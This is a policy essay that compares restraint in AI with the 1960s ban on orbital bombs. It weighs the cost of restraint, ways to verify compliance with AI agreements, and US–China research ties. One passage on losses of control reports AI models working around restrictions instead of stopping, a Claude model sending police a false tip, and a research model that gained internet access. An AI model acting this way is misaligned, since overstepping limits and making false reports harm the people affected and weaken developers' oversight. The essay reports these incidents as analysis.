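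## Would restraint in AI cost as little as giving up bombs in orbit?

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by agreeing not to put bombs in orbit, because their missiles on the ground could already do the job better. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would require about as little sacrifice. Limits on autonomous weapons or hacking would require much more, and limits on frontier AI would require the most, because companies have staked trillions of dollars on the models that would be limited. No AI accident has yet hurt AI's makers as badly as the Starfish Prime nuclear test hurt American satellites.

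### The space treaty as a model

Verity Harding, who ran global public policy at the AI company DeepMind until 2020, has argued since then that the Outer Space Treaty offers lessons for AI. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) pointed out that rival superpowers agreed on the treaty before anyone had walked on the Moon, at a time at least as dangerous as her own. She admitted that it could not deal with space debris, military space forces or private satellite companies. But she thought its modest scope was a strength, because governments settled what they could and then had something to build on. She conceded too much on private companies, since Article VI makes each government responsible for what its own companies do in space.

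Quartz took up her argument and contrasted the treaty's firm wording with the bland AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its example was the ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres. That ban covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, where neither superpower had a base to give up. In the same article, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation objected that any treaty would have gaps or go out of date, so governments would also need a body that could adjust the rules. He added that businesses were already using algorithms everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s.

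In her 2024 book, *AI Needs You*, Harding called AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space had been. The lawyer Simon Chesterman, who reviewed the book, replied in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that neither AI nor space was ever a blank sheet. He also found space a curious example for someone who wants wider public participation, because private interests now drive space activity and Elon Musk dominates the American programme.

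Harding has since used the comparison mainly to argue against the idea of an AI arms race. In June 2026 her project at Cambridge published a collection of essays, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which warns that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her advice to look instead to the Space Race, where diplomacy led rivals to agree on rules. She accepts that countries will compete, but she complained to Khalili (2026), in *Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, that governments lose the habit of cooperating even on small things.

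In *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Scott notes that the Space Race had clear milestones and mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace. AI, by contrast, has no agreed endpoint, and people expect it to change every part of the economy. Limiting a technology with so many uses means giving up more.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of such work say that AI has far more uses than a bomb, is harder to detect, and is built by private companies. Hatz answers that a comparison can still supply concepts, and that learning which old policies would fail, and why, is itself useful. On this view, the space treaty is more useful for the questions it raises about cost than as a text to copy. Hatz also finds that proposals for AI arms control often concentrate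 on specific, well-defined capabilities, so it makes sense to estimate the cost of restraint one use at a time.

### Nuclear launch

Commanders want nuclear weapons to always work when a leader has authorised their use, and never to work otherwise. Paul Scharre, a specialist on military AI, discussed this "always/never dilemma" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez and worried that automation would make it worse. An AI system with the power to launch could help only with "always", for instance by retaliating after an attack had killed the leaders. It would increase the risk of an unauthorised launch, and leaders would be handing over their gravest decision.

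A country with missiles on hidden submarines can already retaliate after a surprise attack, so it gains little from such a system. A country that feared losing its leaders and most of its weapons in a single attack might value it more, much as Schelling thought bombs in orbit could reassure a government worried about surprise attack. On the whole, this is the closest match to 1963, and Washington and Beijing have already made matching statements about it.

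A promise about the launch decision would not cover the uses of AI that armed forces value more. AI can sort warning data and suggest targets, and a president with ten minutes to decide may simply approve what the system recommends. Limits on those uses would require a greater sacrifice, because they would take away speed and information as well as a power that no leader wants to give up.

### Autonomous weapons

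On 21 November 2026, after a week of UN talks in Geneva, countries decided to "elaborate" possible rules by 2028 for weapons that can attack with little or no human control. The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN Secretary-General wanted binding rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

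Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners called it watered down. The orbital ban began with the two countries able to put bombs in orbit, which agreed privately in 1963 and then took a text to the General Assembly. In Geneva, by contrast, countries that mostly lack advanced autonomous weapons were asking the leading producers to give them up, and any one producer could refuse.

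The Pentagon publicly dismissed bombs in orbit in 1962, but it is now reorganising itself around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), he presented it as a response to advances in drones and AI-enabled targeting, and said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly. A memo of 30 November, nine days after the Geneva decision, set 1 October 2027 as the command's start date, though Congress still needs to pass legislation for it. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

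Much of the new command's work will concern drones, most of which people still steer by remote control. A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would therefore leave most of today's drones legal. But it would rule out autonomous strikes, which matter when an enemy jams the radio link or one operator has to manage hundreds of aircraft at once. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, write that Russia and Ukraine both already use drones that can find and destroy a target without explicit human permission. An army that expects to fight this way would give up less under a narrower rule, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people, but it would still give up a lot.

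### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by running the models against simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test. The Zero Energy network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own.

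In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result, since a model that succeeded three times in four would win twelve in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

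The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A well-guarded real network would be harder to enter. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a success rate of 39 per cent on "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

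Large states already employ skilled hackers, so such a model would mainly let them hack more often. A thousand attempts at the median price would cost about $168,000. Bombardment satellites, by contrast, were an expensive way to add firepower, since it would have taken a fleet of them to do the work of one missile. A ban on hacking ability would also hurt defenders, who use the same skill to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

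### The models themselves

Countries would give up the most by limiting the development of frontier AI, because one model serves all these purposes and many peaceful ones. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched on. If two governments agreed not to train anything more capable, they would lose future hacking tools, but also better software, research assistants and the income from selling them.

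The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it overstates spending on AI. Even a tenth of it would be over a thousand times NASA's $250 million limit for Apollo–Soyuz, without adjusting for inflation. Bombardment satellites had no commercial use, so no company lost a market when Kennedy gave them up.

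Governments also have less direct control over AI than they had over orbital weapons. Chesterman notes that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. An American president could cancel a satellite by refusing to pay for it. To stop a training run, he would probably need a law to restrain a private company, and the company's investors would have strong reasons to oppose that law.

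Some restraint at this level would require giving up less. A company can train a capable model and still refuse to help its customers with cyberattacks, as OpenAI's safeguards are meant to ensure. But those safeguards restrict the customers, and a government could still ask the company for a version without them, so most of the military value remains.

### The belief in a decisive advantage

Many American politicians and executives think that the country that leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage over its rival. In the strongest version of this belief, AI systems become good enough to do AI research, so the leader's systems improve faster than its rival's and the gap widens. The leader then uses its better systems to design weapons, break into networks or find submarines, until the rival can no longer defend itself.

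In 1963, Wiesner could tolerate one or two hidden bombs in orbit, because only a large fleet would have mattered. But if a few months' lead in AI could become permanent, even a small secret project would matter, and a government could not safely ignore any cheating. It would also need very good evidence about what its rival was doing.

This belief can lead a government to reject a pause even if it thinks defeat very unlikely. Suppose it thinks that permanent defeat would be 1,000 times as bad as a one-year delay in AI, and that a one-year pause carries a 1 per cent risk of it. The expected loss from that risk is 1,000 × 0.01, or ten times the harm from the delay, so the government would refuse to pause. The same arithmetic can also favour a pause. If rushing carries a 2 per cent risk of an equally bad accident, and a pause would remove that risk, the expected loss from rushing is twice the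 expected loss from the risk of defeat. The dispute therefore depends on which disaster is more likely, and hardly anyone has good evidence about either.

American officials have mostly favoured speed. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 made "dominance in this global race" its main goal. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth's judgement that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people want. Business leaders also promoted the idea. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". Such leaders stood to gain from government support and light regulation, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but does not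 refute it.

Opponents of an agreement add that China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because American companies would obey the rules while the Chinese Communist Party made sure that its own side did not. It cites Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports this view, but the Soviet Union is not known to have broken the ban on bombs in orbit. The Joint Chiefs gave a similar warning about orbital weapons, and Kennedy could overrule them because such weapons were worth so little. The institute's warning about AI depends on the belief that a secret lead would be worth a great deal.

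Arbel and Tokson dispute that belief. They argue that the Space Race had a finish line, the Moon landing, but AI has none, and that a leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival. Even that might fail, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI system could attack. They also argue that technical knowledge spreads to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from its model, Claude.

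Evidence on hacking supports the point about leaks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. The institute cautioned that this might not hold for the larger jumps that closed models made from the spring of 2026.

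If leads are short, a country gives up less by pausing, since it could catch up by copying. But that works only while there is something to copy, and a country that feared losing its lead might stop releasing its models. Arbel and Tokson are less convincing on AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns, as with most technologies, but a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems did years of research in that time. They concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips. Scharre observes that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, which suggests that the Pentagon does not yet spend as if it expected a decisive weapon, although private companies pay for most of the development.

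The chance of an agreement depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right. Kennedy's analysts thought orbital weapons were nearly useless, whereas the American government has said publicly that whoever leads in AI will gain broad economic and military benefits.

### What could play the part of Starfish Prime?

Restraint can still be worth what a country gives up if the forbidden act would hurt the country that commits it. The Starfish Prime nuclear test publicly hurt the United States, and nobody could have aimed its radiation elsewhere.

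A cyberattack that spreads out of control comes close to a nuclear explosion in space, because it can also harm the attacker. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack the same day. NotPetya did not lead to a ban, partly because most cyberattacks do not spread this way. An attacker can usually choose a target, and an AI model that breaks into one power company's network does not affect other networks. Autonomous weapons also mainly harm the enemy they are sent against. Fear of being the next victim could still lead to an agreement, but each side would have to trust the other's promise. By contrast, each superpower had a reason to stop nuclear explosions in space whatever the other did, because electrons from its own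 explosions could damage its own satellites.

Misuse by criminals and other third parties threatens both countries. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers often used cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper, but not new in kind (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate at least seven times that of the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026).

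The United States and China could act against such misuse without giving up their own capabilities, as the superpowers did in 1968 when they agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. But a limit on releasing weights would burden China more, because Chinese companies made GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models that matched older closed ones in the British tests.

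Models that act outside their developers' control are the nearest AI equivalent to trapped radiation, because the developer is usually the first to be exposed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a Claude model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

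OpenAI went further. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Both companies accepted some losses to restrain themselves without a treaty, much as Kennedy wanted to hold back explosions that might endanger the next American astronaut. But the incidents did little damage and happened inside American companies, so Beijing had no direct experience of the danger.

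A serious loss of control would be a shared harm, because a system that nobody controlled could hurt the country that built it as well as others. Hatz finds that scholars see no agreement on AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Even agreement among experts might not be enough to produce restraint. American scientists knew about trapped radiation before Starfish Prime, and their government carried out the test anyway.

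## Could one country see another break an AI agreement?

A government can find most of the buildings where a rival trains its largest AI models, but it cannot tell from outside what the computers in them are doing. Under the military-significance test, this monitoring is adequate if the rival could not hide a violation large enough to matter. For the biggest training runs of 2026, the answer depends on whether a rival could conceal 10,000 chips or 100,000. The number of chips a violator needs is also falling.

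### What shows from outside

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the nonprofit research institute finds and measures data centres in commercial satellite images. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate the site's cooling capacity, then its power, then its number of chips. On 3 December 2026 the institute estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

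The method works in China as well as the United States. Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI judged that one building there was operating, partly because the moving fans left coloured streaks in a satellite image from August 2026.

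Large sites are also visible long before anyone can use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the largest American sites take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Images can also show that what a company has built doesn't match what it announced or had permits for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a firm in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it had completed the steel structures of a new data centre, but images showed that the foundations were unfinished. That same month, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had permits for 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones.

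Chip sales provide a separate check. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Other evidence comes from people and documents. Building permits list generators, job adverts show which skills a laboratory is hiring for, and intelligence services can recruit insiders or break into networks. But a government that learns of a violation by spying may be unable to prove it without exposing its source. The German reports about Sputnik-S have this weakness.

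### One training run in numbers

Companies rarely publish how much compute a model took to train. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That higher figure is rough, but it allows a calculation:

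1. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that most large training runs use. In practice it might manage half of that.
2. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would therefore contribute about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.
3. Dividing 1.3 × 10²⁷ by that number gives about 169,000 chips.
4. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, uses 1,246 MW for 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.84 kilowatts each. At that rate the run would need about 143 MW. The Huawei chips at Horinger use about 2.1 kilowatts for the same work, which would raise the total to about 355 MW.

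Cooling and other equipment would add 20 to 50 per cent to either figure. To hide such a run in a new building, a country would have to conceal a power supply large enough for a small city.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. They base the 10 MW figure on one researcher's software, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the smaller ones. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers that look out of place on a modest building. At 1 MW the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

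A government that tried to hide a site could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. The run in the example would take five months on 100,000 chips but more than four years on 10,000, by which time the model would be badly out of date. A ban on such runs therefore passes the military-significance test if a rival could hide at most 10,000 chips, and fails if it could hide 100,000.

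Hiding a data center underwater is less promising than it sounds. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that the sea would solve the cooling problem, but that technicians need constant access to the cables and chips. One of Meta's training runs, on about 16,000 chips, was interrupted unexpectedly every three hours on average.

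### What stays out of sight

A country could break the agreement inside a data centre that others already know about. The run in the example would take up about a ninth of Colossus 2, and less than 1 per cent of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. From above, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Counting satellites was a useful check in 1963 because few were in orbit, but data centres are common and companies have many innocent reasons to build them.

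Outsiders may not know who is using a data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 123,000 H100 chips, but says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as ready within a year, but warns that it is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

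A model's abilities are also hard to judge from outside. Foreign researchers can test a model that a company sells or publishes, but not one that it keeps for its own staff or its government. The size of the training run is only a rough guide, because developers can improve a model afterwards with much less compute.

Weapons are even harder to check, because a drone that needs a person's approval for each strike can have the same airframe, camera and processor as one that doesn't. A software update could remove the need for approval. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are also easy to copy. A trillion of them, at one byte each, fit on a portable drive.

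### Why a smaller violation may come to matter

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, the number of chips needed in the example would fall from 169,000 to 10,000 in about two years and eight months. It would take nearly five years at the slow end of the range and less than two at the fast end.

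The estimate rests on models released up to 2023, and specialists still argue about what caused the gains. In one exchange, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum writer cites recent models with much larger savings but accepts that some come from better data or from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A secret project can distil a stronger model only if someone has already built one, so a ban that stopped the leading companies would remove distillation as a source of savings, though others would remain.

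These figures are for the cost of making a model. The price of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of nine to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. A cheater with a secret model could therefore run it on few chips, but that doesn't make the model any easier to train.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a secret project mattered only when it could match the world's best model, its site would have to get bigger every year and would become easier to find. But an agreement that stopped the best models from improving would also end that growth. As training methods improved, a cheater would need less compute each year to match those models, so violations would become harder to detect the longer the agreement lasted.

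One answer is to set the limit very low from the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. On the assumptions in the example, about 130 H100s could exceed that limit in three months, too few for a satellite to detect. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would put the limit at 10²⁷, which would take about 130,000 chips to reach in the same time. The lower limit leaves a wide safety margin for better methods, but governments could enforce it only from inside the data centres.

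### How governments might look inside

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed account of how countries could check each other's compliance. Under its approach, governments would have to confirm both that each declared use of a large number of chips is what its owner says it is and that nobody is using chips without declaring them. Most proposals combine four kinds of measure.

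**A register of chips** would cover the second task. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the packaging plant and track it to a declared site. At any audit, the chips at declared sites and those destroyed under supervision should add up to the number made. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for new chips today, partly because nobody could build a secret factory for them. It would do less about the millions already sold. Software that makes a chip report its location would help, but the owner could probably tamper with it on current chips or feed it a false position.

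**Records of what the chips do** would cover the first task. Security features inside each chip could log the code and data it used, or devices attached to the outside could copy the traffic between chips or measure their power use. To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat random stretches of it on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They would also check whether the declared jobs accounted for all the work the chips did. If a site's meters showed its chips busy all month and the declared jobs accounted for only 60 per cent of their capacity, the owner would have to explain the rest.

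Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices they would need do not exist yet. They judged that a determined government could probably evade both the checks built into chips and the external ones until researchers had made substantial progress. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods as unfinished.

**Inspectors and informants** could be used now, without new technology. Under MIRI's draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and a site would have to switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. Any party could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a place it suspected. Countries could also use whistleblower schemes and interviews with staff,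 though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Under the START I nuclear arms treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could stay at certain missile plants around the clock and examine every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Inspectors can easily spot a truck big enough for a missile, but a van could carry hundreds of AI chips. Inspectors also tend to need a lead. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors confirmed a violation by Iran after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002.

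**Tests that reveal only whether a party kept a rule** are meant to avoid the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring good enough to catch cheating may expose too much. A company's weights, code and data are so valuable that no government would hand them to a rival's inspectors. Instead, both sides could vet a small cluster of computers and guard it together. The company would load its model, the computers would run an agreed test, and only a pass or fail result would leave the room. Each side would have to be certain that the other had not built a secret channel into the hardware or supplied a doctored model. Baker and colleagues say such clusters still need to be built, and recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the clusters.

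### Which rules could governments check?

The table sorts some possible rules by how well one government could check another's compliance with methods available at the end of 2026 or in development. The sorting is a judgement, and a breakthrough in on-chip security could move several rules up.

| Rule | How another government could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable from outside** | | |
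| No new data centres above 100 MW | Satellite images of construction | Existing sites can still train new models |
| Large data centres must shut down | Heat and fan movement | Small or disguised sites |
| No publication of the most capable models' weights | A published model is open to everyone | Theft and private sharing |
| **Checkable with inspectors or trusted devices** | | |
| No training above a set amount of compute | Chip register, records and repeated samples of the work | Hidden chips, and better methods that need fewer of them |
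| Safety tests before release | Sealed tests on declared models | A company could submit a different model |
| **Not reliably checkable** | | |
| No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Spies or defectors | The software is inside secret command systems |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Evidence after an attack | Software can change the weapon's behaviour |
| No research on certain training methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | A few people can work with little equipment |
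| No secret copies of another country's model | Spies or defectors | The copy may be on a single drive |

A complete shutdown is easier to check than a limit on use, because inspectors or satellites only have to confirm that a site is off. But a shutdown would also sacrifice far more, because it would stop permitted work too. Governments that want to keep most uses of AI will need better monitoring tools than governments willing to close everything.

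People who want a long halt worry about the research rule, because new methods could undermine every limit on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a rule, including methods for finding secret projects and for monitoring organisations that declare risky work. None could work like the count of satellites in 1963, because ideas can't be detected through heat or building permits.

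A rule can be acceptable even if it is hard to check. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions may be good enough without checks, because a country would gain so little by breaking it. But a limit on AI training could fail the military-significance test even with inspectors, if leaders thought one hidden model would be decisive.

### Promises nobody can check

Supporters of unverified promises can point to the ban on bombs in orbit, which in 1967 gave the State Department's legal adviser a reason to oppose an orbital missile defence. A public promise on AI could help officials in the same way, and give an employee who discovered a violation a rule to cite. Governments sometimes stand by their promises even without inspections. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, although satellites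 could still count the missiles and bombers.

MIRI, which wants some of the strictest checks anyone has proposed, would also begin with promises. Its *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Talks on verifiable limits would come later, while researchers worked on ways to check them.

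The strongest argument against this approach is the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not stop the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably have to be built on effective verification. An unchecked promise constrains governments unequally, because one with a free press and independent courts is more likely to be caught breaking it. Such a promise can also encourage the honest side to stop looking for violations.

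The two precedents differ mainly in how much a country expected to gain by cheating, which was little from a bomb in orbit and evidently more from biological weapons. An unchecked promise is therefore reasonable for nuclear launch but a poor choice for a ban on training frontier models. Advance notice of large training runs falls somewhere in between. A government could leave a run off its list, but if one of its companies later sold a model that must have taken 100,000 chips to train, the other side would know a notice was missing.

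## Could AI researchers in rival countries work together?

AI researchers in the United States and China know each other much better than American and Soviet space scientists did in the 1960s. They publish at the same conferences, use the same methods and have often studied at the same universities. But companies now build most of the strongest models and keep their methods secret, and research collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. Rivals could most safely work together on common rules and ways to check compliance. A shared laboratory would be much harder, because each side would have to reveal a lot about its own work.

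### How close are the two research communities?

Tens of thousands of researchers attend the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main places to present new AI work. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), China overtook the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the top contributor.

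Many researchers at American institutions also come from China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Yang Zhilin, one who returned, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He founded Moonshot AI, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models.

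American and Soviet space engineers had no comparable ties, but fewer people are now forming them. AI talent migration to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The 87 who stayed had arrived before most of that decline.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017, although Americans do most of that research without foreign co-authors. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. They found that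 the number of US–Chinese papers grew from 2000 to 2021 but fell further and further below the number expected by chance, given how much each country collaborates internationally.

Both findings can be true. If two large countries would be expected to produce 1,000 joint papers in a year by chance and their researchers wrote 800, they collaborated less than expected but could still have written more joint papers than any other pair of countries.

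More recent studies also show a decline in AI collaboration between the United States and China. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that this collaboration peaked in 2019. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less joint work by the two countries. Politics explains part of the decline. The first Trump administration's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, and visa restrictions have kept other researchers away. The pandemic also contributed. Sheehan and Zhuang note that flights between the two countries were still below 30 per cent of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025.

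In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to ban every institution under American sanctions, including Huawei. They withdrew the rule four days later and apologised, saying they had meant to ban only those on a narrower list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. By then the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national science body, had stopped funding scholars to attend. Under its *Statement* (2026), papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 will also no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its projects. The association kept this policy after the apology. When NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference in 2013, it settled the matter by reversing its decision. In 2026, however, Chinese scientists had their own conferences to promote, and some saw the NeurIPS mistake as a reason to rely on those conferences.

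### What the companies keep back

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies make more than 90 per cent of notable AI models and increasingly withhold their training code, dataset size and parameter count. The most capable models are the least transparent. A professor at Berkeley or Tsinghua therefore cannot offer a company's training methods to foreign researchers the way Hugh Dryden could offer NASA's own satellite data to the Soviet Academy in 1962.

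Companies also have reasons to distrust one another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying its model through fraudulent accounts, one of several accusations of theft. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes such accusations continuing while officials discussed cooperation in September. Washington also restricts China's access to advanced chips to protect the US lead in AI.

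Commercial rivalry can get in the way of cooperation even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Any customer could already use these models, so the companies had little to hide from each other.

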